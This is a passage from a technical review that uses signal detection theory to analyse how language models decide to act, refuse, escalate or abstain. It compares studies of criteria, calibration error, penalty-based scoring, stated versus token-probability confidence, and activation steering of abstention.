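|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | calling a listed function | +0.70 | +0.51 |
| QuestBench | saying there is enough information to answer | +0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | choosing the tool call among four replies | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | saying a tool would be needed | +0.02 | +0.19 |

Sensitivity carried over to three of the four benchmarks. The criterion hardly carried over to any, since its result for BFCL depends on three models and falls to +0.21 without them.

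For instance, gemma-2-9b and Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same criterion on FLIPACT, at +2.91 and +2.88, but on When2Call the Gemma model was conservative (+0.76) and the Qwen model permissive (−0.52). The bias toward answering "No" may explain this difference, because it accounts for most of the Qwen model's reluctance on FLIPACT, and the answers on When2Call are letters instead. It can't explain the results for phi-4, which was reluctant on FLIPACT under both wordings but permissive on When2Call.

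The benchmarks' different zero points can't explain the missing correlation either, because a shift that affected every model equally would leave the correlation unchanged. Chance might be hiding a modest correlation, since 18 models are too few to rule out one of 0.4. Training that moved the FLIPACT criterion towards acting also moved c in the same direction on six other benchmarks, which suggests that the benchmarks have something in common.

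A model's instructions can also change how readily it acts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same analysis to refusals. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c means that a model refuses more readily. They tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed helpful answers, and every model had a lower c with the refusal prompts. At a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

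After accounting for the model and the clarity of the prompt, the type of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% of that in d′. Both measures varied much more between models than between prompts. There is less evidence for the newest systems, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 30 requests per condition.

A model can therefore have a typical readiness to refuse, or to approve tool use, without having one general threshold for action. An operator who wants to know whether a coding agent acts too readily has to test the agent on coding tasks, with the system prompt it will run with, because a caution score from another kind of test is a poor substitute.

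### Applying the theory to confidence

The same mathematics can describe a model's confidence in its own answers, with a right answer as the signal and the model's confidence as the evidence. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked three small open models 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The study measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

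Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a change in payoffs, which moves people's criterion without affecting their sensitivity, and found that it did not. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion shifted, but AUROC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models had gained no knowledge and gave fewer right answers. The accuracy of the Llama-3-8B base model on one question set fell from 59% to 34%. Changing the payoffs in a human experiment leaves the stimulus the same, but raising the temperature can change the model's answer, which is the thing being judged.

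This criterion also differs from FLIPACT's. It describes where a model's answers fall on its own confidence scale, and the models were not choosing between answering and abstaining. A system prompt asking for caution made the two instruction-tuned models decline about 10% of questions, but their measured criterion moved by at most 0.11.

Token probability also reflects fluency as well as correctness. When Cacioli had the models score the official right answers, they usually gave them lower probabilities than the wrong answers they had generated themselves. But they gave the right answers clearly higher probabilities than randomly chosen wrong answers.

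A second study measures how well confidence tracks correctness given how much the model knows. Better evidence should help a model both answer correctly and notice its errors, so comparing models on confidence alone partly measures their knowledge. Psychologists correct for this with *meta-d′*, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with a d′ of 1.28, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would with a d′ of 0.64, its M-ratio is 0.5. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means confidence uses all the available information. However, recent work has challenged the view that the ratio is fully independent of sensitivity and bias.

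In early versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli applied the M-ratio to answers from four models, including those from the first study. The July 2026 version withdraws that analysis. An open question such as "Who painted this?" involves no choice between two alternatives, so d′ can't be measured separately. Cacioli had calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1.

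Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information share = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing the system's confidence. I is the average reduction in that uncertainty after seeing it. Of the two imaginary systems, System A scores 0 because it has the same confidence in everything. System B scores about 0.30, and relabelling its inflated estimates wouldn't change that.

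On one set of questions, the four real models' scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.30 for the Llama-3-8B base model, and AUROC ranked them in the same order. The difference matters when models can abstain. Gemma-2-9B was right on 62.7% of all questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 58.4%, but when each model kept only the half of its answers in which it was most confident, Llama was right more often, at 82.8% compared with Gemma's 80.1%.

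The July version also corrects a scoring error. The automatic scorer often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence, so it penalised wordy models. It had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral-7B fell from first to third among the four models in how informative its confidence was. The reported pattern that less accurate models have more informative confidence no longer held.

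In the first study, which used the same answers and scorer, Cacioli rated Mistral-7B as a better discriminator than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 1.97 to 1.39 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread. The revised analysis reverses the order, with 1.12 for Mistral and 1.35 for Llama. The rise in discrimination with temperature also looks doubtful, since the information share stayed nearly flat for three of the four models between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

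### What expected calibration error hides

Cacioli used Mistral and Llama to show that expected calibration error can favour the weaker discriminator. That example no longer holds under the new scoring, but the criticism is still valid. System A, for example, is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate.

The measure also discards the direction of an error. A model that is always 15 points overconfident gets the same score as one that is always 15 points underconfident. Raising the overconfident model's confidence by 15 points, by mistake, would double its error.

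Opposite errors can cancel before the average is taken. A model might give every answer 70% confidence but be right on 90% of history questions and 50% of science questions. If the test has equal numbers of each, the calibration error is zero, although the model is overconfident about science by 20 percentage points. Real models also vary by subject. Cacioli found that confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models.

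Finally, calibration error doesn't depend on how the system acts. System Y has zero calibration error but acts as recklessly as System X. The next table shows how each of the four faults would affect each measure if it were the system's only fault.

| Fault | AUROC of the estimates | Calibration error | d′ of the actions | c of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor discrimination | low | can be zero | low | depends on the threshold |
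| Biased estimate | normal | high | normal | shifted |
| Misplaced threshold | normal | normal | normal | shifted |
| Estimate not used | normal | normal | low | depends on how often the system acts |

Each fault produces a different pattern across the row if the AUROC and calibration columns come from the estimate the system actually uses.

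## What happens when the costs or the odds are changed?

An observer who can't read a system's estimate can still change the conditions under which the system acts. The observer can raise the penalty for a wrong answer and check whether the system then needs a higher chance of being right before it acts. The observer can also tell the system its chance of being right and check how high that chance must be before it acts. Systems X and Y respond alike to a rising penalty, so only the second test can distinguish them. The penalty test is still useful because it can reveal that a system ignores the penalty.

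Suppose a system's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. It should answer half the questions at a penalty of 1 and only a tenth at a penalty of 9. A system that answers the same questions at both penalties is either ignoring the penalty or almost certain of everything it answers. A system that gives every answer a 99.5% chance of being right should answer at any penalty up to 199. Answering the same questions at both penalties therefore suggests a faulty decision rule only if other evidence shows that the system is less sure than that.

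| Fault | Penalty rises from 1 to 9 | System learns its chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor discrimination | may switch from answering everything to answering nothing | acts when it should |
| Biased estimate | answers less, but still too much or too little | acts when it should |
| Misplaced threshold | answers less, unless the threshold is fixed | acts at the wrong chance |
| Estimate not used | little or no change | little or no change |

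The right-hand column assumes that the system adopts the supplied chance as its estimate.

### Supplying the odds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the odds. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. Their four main datasets record human decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

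Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model saw a case and a line from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by their features. For example, one line showed that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then predicted the outcome. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human.

Every model escalated less as the supplied accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. A low value means the model acts more readily, though their introduction reverses this once. The right-hand column below gives the penalty that would justify each value.

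| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half its cases | Matching penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 4.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A value over 100% means that the fitted line stays above half even when the supplied accuracy is perfect. The basic prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. They show what each model does when it has to guess the stakes. Model size doesn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

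DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then ran the same tasks without the accuracy figure. Suppose a model escalates 80% of cases when the figure is 60%, 50% when it is 75%, and 20% when it is 90%. Without a figure, it escalates 30%. The first three rates fall on a straight line, on which a 30% escalation rate corresponds to an accuracy of 85%, so the model is acting as if it were right 85% of the time. If it is actually right 77% of the time, it is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

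By this method, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but this was because its errors largely cancelled out. Its self-estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one loan condition to 27 points too high in one toxicity condition.

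A model can be both overconfident and cautious because its estimate and its threshold are separate quantities. Mixtral 8x7B behaves as if it were right 97% of the time, which is far too high, but its threshold is even higher, so it escalates most cases. Correcting only its estimate would make it escalate even more. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, slightly underestimates its accuracy in most conditions, but its threshold is so low that it usually acts anyway.

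### Do models take the figure at face value?

The supplied figure is a decision tree's accuracy on a group of cases, which may differ from the model's chance of being right about one of them. For example, an applicant with a good credit score may also have heavy debts. If the tree predicts approval with 91% accuracy and the model predicts rejection, the figure implies that the model has only a 9% chance of being right. Even an ideal model would sometimes have reason to adjust that number.

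As the example of X averaging two numbers showed, a tester can misjudge the threshold of a model that mixes the figure it is given with its own estimate. The size and direction of the error depend on that estimate. If the real threshold is 75% and the model weights both numbers equally, its threshold will appear to be 60% if its own estimate is 90%, and 90% if its estimate is 60%.

The inferred self-estimate is more robust. When a model that estimates its own accuracy at 90% is given no figure, it relies on that estimate alone. The figure that produces the same behaviour is also 90%, because averaging 90% with 90% gives 90%.

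In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured how much weight small open models give to a stated probability. Each model received its own answer to a factual question and a stated probability that the answer was correct, then either gave the answer or abstained. Versions of OLMo 3 gave the stated probability 89% to 98% of the weight. Versions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave it only 42% to 55% and otherwise relied on their own assessment of the answer. Researchers therefore have to check whether each model accepts the stated probability as given.

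The method of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also assumes that a model's threshold is the same with or without the figure. But quoting an error rate in the prompt might make a model more careful. Suppose a model has an accurate estimate of 75%, and its threshold is 75% with a figure and 65% without one. Without the figure, it escalates as rarely as it would with the figure and an estimate of 85%. The tester would conclude that the model overestimates itself by 10 points, although only its threshold has changed.

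A fifth dataset, on whom a driverless car should save in an accident, gives reason to doubt that thresholds stay fixed across subjects. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that acted most readily on the main tasks, escalated 68% of these dilemmas with the figure and 71% without it. The other five models tested escalated at least 84% either way.

Models differ widely in how often they escalate, and these differences don't depend on either assumption because they appear under identical prompts. But the assumptions do affect how much of the differences is attributed to beliefs and how much to thresholds, as well as the count of 201 overconfident cases.

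### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told two models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. This corresponds to a penalty of 3, so the best threshold is 75%. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the supplied accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
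| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost statement | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The cost statement barely helped Qwen3.5-9B until the model could also reason before choosing. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, which cancelled the benefit. GPT-5-mini gained from the cost statement even at its lowest reasoning setting, which doesn't switch reasoning off completely.

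These gains are substantial, but they don't prove that the models used the number four. Both started with thresholds near 55%, so anything that made them more cautious would have raised their scores. A stricter test would be to give the same statement to GPT-5-nano, whose threshold of 91% is too high for these costs. If that model used the number, it would escalate less. Varying the cost ratio would also help, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did so only for a model they had fine-tuned to do the calculation.

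### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty over a much wider range in a test called RiskEval, published in January 2026. They gave ten models very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt stated the scoring rule, with a penalty λ between 0.1 and 100. The best threshold therefore rose from 9% to 99%.

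Abstention rates and the models' stated confidence barely changed. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had applied the best rule to its stated confidence. They divided scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

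| | HLE | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 67% | 86% |
| Expected calibration error | 58 points | 9 points |
| Score from its own choices | −0.537 | −0.181 |
| Score from the best rule | −0.087 | +0.007 |
| Score from always abstaining | 0 | 0 |

On HLE, the better rule recovers most of GPT-5-mini's loss, but the score remains below zero. With accurate estimates, the best rule can't lose points on average, so the remaining loss must come from wrong answers given with very high confidence. GPT-5-mini therefore has both a bad decision rule and bad beliefs on these questions.

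The improvement on HLE also doesn't show that the stated confidence was useful. At these penalties, the best rule is to answer only when confidence is at least 91%, so most of the gain comes from answering less. Always abstaining would have scored even higher for all ten models.

GPQA Diamond gives better evidence of a faulty rule because GPT-5-mini's confidence was much closer to its accuracy there. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence of 86% was below every threshold in this range, yet its choices matched the best rule only 16% of the time. Averaged over all penalties, the best rule raised its score from 0.252 to 0.320. Always abstaining would score 0, so its confidence helped identify questions worth answering.

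Applying the best rule can also hurt performance when a model's stated confidence is too low. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano answered nearly every question correctly, but its average stated confidence was 81%. Following the rule would have lowered its overall score from 0.434 to 0.425.

The RiskEval prompt may have contributed to the flat response, since it asked each model to "provide your best answer". Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports abstention rates for eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained 0% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Some leading models are therefore no longer generally unwilling to abstain, though these rates don't show whether the models respond to penalties.

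### The size of the penalty and the wording of the prompt

A model may abstain more under a scoring rule simply because the prompt mentions abstaining, without comparing its estimate with a threshold. Moon separated these two explanations in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a threshold and told the model to abstain below it. Some prompts also limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain".

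At a threshold of 75%, that extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

Moon also used a check that doesn't require knowing the model's estimate. If the estimate stays fixed, raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so a model that declines a question at 50% and answers it at 90% can't be following the rule. Such reversals affected 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model. They could still come from random variation or from the stated threshold changing the estimate.

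Moon told models their chance of being right and varied both that chance and the threshold for answering. When the stated chance is between 60% and 85%, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should turn most decisions from answering to abstaining. At 20%, 40% or 95%, it should change nothing. Moon subtracted the average change in the second group from that in the first, so a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037, while even a model that followed the threshold only gradually could score about 0.22.

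Two larger models did better on this test, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. But when they judged their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily make the same comparison with its own estimate.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar contrast in multiple-choice mathematics. They looked at questions each model had reliably solved, and removed the right option from each so that abstaining was always best. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option about 13% of the time whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Explicitly telling it to abstain if no option was valid cut its wrong choices from 23.5% to 12.8%.

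The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it seems, because a right answer earned 4 points in this test and the best confidence threshold for answering therefore rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that was 40% sure of a wrong option should have chosen it at all three penalties.

Rewarding abstention also changes the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and abstaining earned 0.4. Answering is then worthwhile when p − (1 − p) ≥ 0.4, or when p is at least 70%. Removing the reward and raising the penalty to about 2.33 points would give the same threshold, so a system that maximised its expected score would answer the same questions under both schemes. However, Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influenced behaviour more than anything else they put in the prompt. Moon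 suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

Some models respond to the size of the penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used four scoring schemes whose best thresholds for answering ranged from 11% to 89%. According to Moon, the models refused more as the penalty grew, but not as much as they should have. They chose better when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs. Moon also cites tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, the models still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Moon reports a similar finding by Kumaran and colleagues, that large models adjusted to an explicit confidence cutoff but did not follow it exactly.

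### Changing the risk without offering abstention

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested whether a warning about risk moves the criterion c from signal detection theory. The models chose between two answers and couldn't abstain. One task asked whether a sentence was positive or negative, another whether it came from speech or writing, and a third whether a "the" had been removed from it. The prompt described one answer as high-risk, the other as high-risk, or didn't mention risk.

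A model that takes the warning into account should require more evidence before giving the risky answer. The table shows how much c changed when the warning switched from one answer to the other. Each estimate of c uses at least 10,000 sentences.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
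| Missing "the" | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

All the shifts go in the expected direction, and GPT-5's are large. On the speech-or-writing task, its c rose from −0.13 without a warning to 1.00 when the warning was about the second answer. If d′ stayed at 2.3, GPT-5 would go from giving the second answer about 90% of the time to 56% when that answer is right, and from 15% to 2% when it is wrong.

The other two models responded less consistently. A warning about the second answer on the speech-or-writing task had no significant effect on Mistral, and a warning about the first answer on the missing-word task had no significant effect on DeepSeek. The warnings also changed d′ in some cases, by as much as 41% for GPT-5 on the missing-word task, so they did more than move a criterion along a fixed scale of evidence.

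These results are compatible with RiskEval's finding about numerical penalties and abstention, but they conflict with the broader reading that language models can't adapt to risk. Servajean and Servajean described the risk in words and used only one level of it, so their test shows whether models adjust in the right direction but not whether they adjust enough. A model can also respond to their warning by favouring the safer answer, whereas in RiskEval it has to abstain. In both studies, models differed and some hardly responded.

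The shift in c could come from a higher threshold for the risky answer or from a lower estimate of the probability that it is right, because c cannot distinguish between the two.

### One score for many thresholds

Results at one penalty may not hold at another, and a tester often doesn't know which penalty a model's users will face. Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) therefore averages utility over every threshold from 0 to 1. It uses the same scoring rule as before, with the penalty written as t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold that penalty implies.

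The score assumes that the system answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t. It therefore answers at all thresholds from 0 to s. A right answer earns 1 at each of them, for a total of s. For a wrong answer, adding up the costs over the same range gives

−∫₀ˢ t / (1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

BAS is the average of these values over all questions.

| Stated confidence | Value if right | Value if wrong |
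|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.19 |
| 80% | +0.80 | −0.81 |
| 95% | +0.95 | −2.05 |
| 99% | +0.99 | −3.62 |

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score for confidence s is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope, 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − s), is zero when s equals p, so accurate confidence earns the highest expected score. Wu and colleagues prove that this remains true when some thresholds count more than others, as long as every threshold has a positive weight.

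BAS reflects both calibration and discrimination. System A scores 0.23, while System B ranks its answers better but scores only 0.16 because it overstates its confidence. Correcting B's confidence by hand, as before, raises its score to 0.36.

This score differs most clearly from expected calibration error when a model makes a few extremely confident mistakes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error (68.1 and 68.8 points) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. All 12 models tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, so abstaining on every question would have been better than following their stated confidence.

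The score depends on how the tester asks for confidence. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with probabilities and kept the most probable one, its score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, though its accuracy changed little. The score also depends on how much weight each threshold gets. The standard version gives only about 9% of the weight to penalties above 10, where Wang and colleagues found the largest losses.

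BAS takes a model's stated confidence and assumes that the system follows the best rule for answering or abstaining, so despite its name it doesn't measure the model's own choices. On questions that X and Y both get right 60% of the time, X's inflated confidence would score 0.14 and Y's accurate confidence 0.23. Y's score is the highest possible on those questions, even though Y still answers them at a penalty of 3, where it should abstain.

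## Do stated confidence and internal probes reveal what a model believes?

RiskEval and the Behavioral Alignment Score both treat a model's stated confidence as its actual estimate. If the two differ, a tester may blame the model's beliefs for a fault in its decision rule, or the reverse. Token probabilities and probes are other ways to measure the estimate, but they have problems too.

| Reading | How researchers get it | How it can mislead |
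|---|---|---|
| Token probability | take the probability of the chosen answer from the output layer | it is often far too high, and nearly constant once a model has reasoned its way to an answer |
| Stated confidence | ask the model, usually after it has answered | it may reflect readiness to give the answer as well as the chance that the answer is right |
| Probe | train a classifier on activations from cases with known outcomes | it may pick up information that the model never uses |

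### What token probabilities measure

Raw token probabilities are usually too extreme. Researchers often correct them by temperature scaling, which divides the output layer's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose the constant that best fits a separate set of questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues needed a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for a DeepSeek model. In a choice between two options, dividing the scores by 4.1 lowers a raw probability of 99% to 75%, and dividing them by 29.3 lowers it to 54%.

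This correction makes biased estimates harder to diagnose because it removes the bias, replacing the model's own scale with the true success rate. On answers that are right 80% of the time, System X's estimate is 92% and System Y's is 80%, but a perfect correction would give 80% for both. A scaled token probability measures how good the model's evidence is, which may differ from the model's own estimate of how good it is.

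A raw token probability may also partly reflect how the model regulates its confidence, not just the evidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which affect how uncertain a model's next-token prediction is by changing the scale of its final normalisation step.

Token probability is also hard to use with models that reason before answering. They have usually settled on an answer by the time they write it, so its token probability is close to 100% whether or not it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) cut off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer. On hard expert questions, Gemini 3 Flash's token probability at that point had an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.58 once the reasoning was complete,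 compared with 0.63 for stated confidence.

### Confidence with and without a way out

Kumaran and colleagues measured models' confidence before mentioning abstention. In the first phase, they gave four models 1,000 factual questions and required them to choose one of four options for each. They recorded the scaled token probability of the chosen option. In a separate call, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate the chance that the answer was right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

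In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the first-phase token probability C:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T) / s))

Here T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and s is the policy temperature. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and s was about 20 percentage points. According to that curve, GPT-4o abstains on 73% of questions when its confidence is 57% and on 27% when its confidence is 97%.

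| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention when allowed | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether the model abstained as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily Wikipedia supplied relevant text. This counts against the idea that the model just abstains on questions that look hard. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

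GPT-4o's 77% depends partly on the prompt, which told models to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no right answer (all of them had one), and said it was "better to be safe than sorry". In Kumaran's later experiment, removing similar warnings cut GPT-4o's abstention rate from 72% to 35%.

The figure is also uncertain. In the paper's regression for GPT-4o with confidence as the only predictor, the coefficients put the halfway point at 56% (2.746 / 4.871). The coefficients for the other three models do reproduce their published thresholds.

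An implicit threshold also doesn't separate belief from decision rule. Since scaling removes bias, 77% is the true chance of being right at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain. As with Systems X and Y, that figure could reflect the model's estimates, its threshold or both.

The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to fit a curve well. However, a model that hardly ever abstains is a good candidate for having a confidence estimate that it doesn't use when deciding whether to answer. The finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained fairly often.

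### Steering the model's confidence

Confidence might predict abstention without causing it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3 27B's activations while it ran. They took 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

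The abstention rate was about 28% without steering. It rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this effect passed through confidence and how much through the decision policy. They measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, and policy as the change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence in its best answer. By these measures, 67.1% of the effect passed through confidence and 26.2% through policy.

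The confidence measure includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome the measure is supposed to explain. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the best answer's probability fell below the abstention option's. The steering direction also came from the difference between these two probabilities. The analysis therefore largely shows that pushing a model towards abstaining makes it abstain.

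A change of threshold could pass for a change of confidence. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 37%, abstaining has 25%, and the other three answers share the remaining 38%. An intervention triples the weight on abstaining and leaves the evidence for the four answers alone. The probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the best answer falls to 25% and abstaining rises to 50%. The best answer is as strong as before relative to the other three, but the difference between it and abstaining drops from +12 to −25 points, which the analysis would count as a loss of confidence.

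As steering made Gemma answer more questions, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Either inflated confidence estimates or a lower threshold for answering could explain the drop. The experiment shows that this direction in the model's activations controls abstention, but it gives only weak evidence about whether it does so by changing the estimates or the threshold.

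### Following a stated cutoff

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues set the threshold themselves, varying it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They told models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right, and to give it only if that figure was above the threshold. Otherwise, the models were to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

All four models abstained more as the cutoff rose, and their first-phase confidence still helped predict which questions they would answer. But at 80% confidence, all four were more cautious than the instruction required. They should have been undecided between answering and abstaining when the cutoff was also 80%, but the fitted cutoffs at which they were undecided were 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o.

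DeepSeek came closest on average but switched very gradually. According to its curve, at 80% confidence it abstains on 34% of questions when the cutoff is 50% and on only 65% when the cutoff is 100%.

Gemma followed the instruction only after the researchers reworded it. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time at cutoffs below 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a cutoff of 100%. The result therefore shows that Gemma can follow a cutoff when given a favourable prompt, but not that it usually will.

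Kumaran and colleagues conclude that cutoffs mainly change the decision policy rather than the underlying confidence. Their evidence is that first-phase confidence keeps its predictive power. However, they recorded that confidence before giving any cutoff, so the cutoff could not have changed the recorded values. The model might still have formed a different estimate when it read the cutoff.

The same phase shows why the timing of a measurement matters. When the researchers measured the probability of the best answer after the cutoff instruction, it predicted abstention so well that adding the cutoff barely improved the prediction, because the supposed estimate already included the cutoff's effect.

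### Stated confidence and the readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may reflect its decision about whether to abstain, even when nobody has mentioned abstaining. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet it improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability.

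Kumaran examined this further in eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The study compared how well stated confidence predicted that choice with how well it predicted correctness:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

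The average gap was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. It was close to zero for token probability in the models that didn't reason first.

A positive gap proves little by itself, as Kumaran acknowledges. A model might be 80% confident in ten answers, of which eight are right, and 60% confident in ten others, of which six are right. If it commits to an answer whenever its confidence is at least 70%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62. The gap is 0.38, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and its stated confidence matches its actual estimates.

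Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain and examined what was left. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder predicted their later decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether their answers were correct (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is largely a report of "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer.

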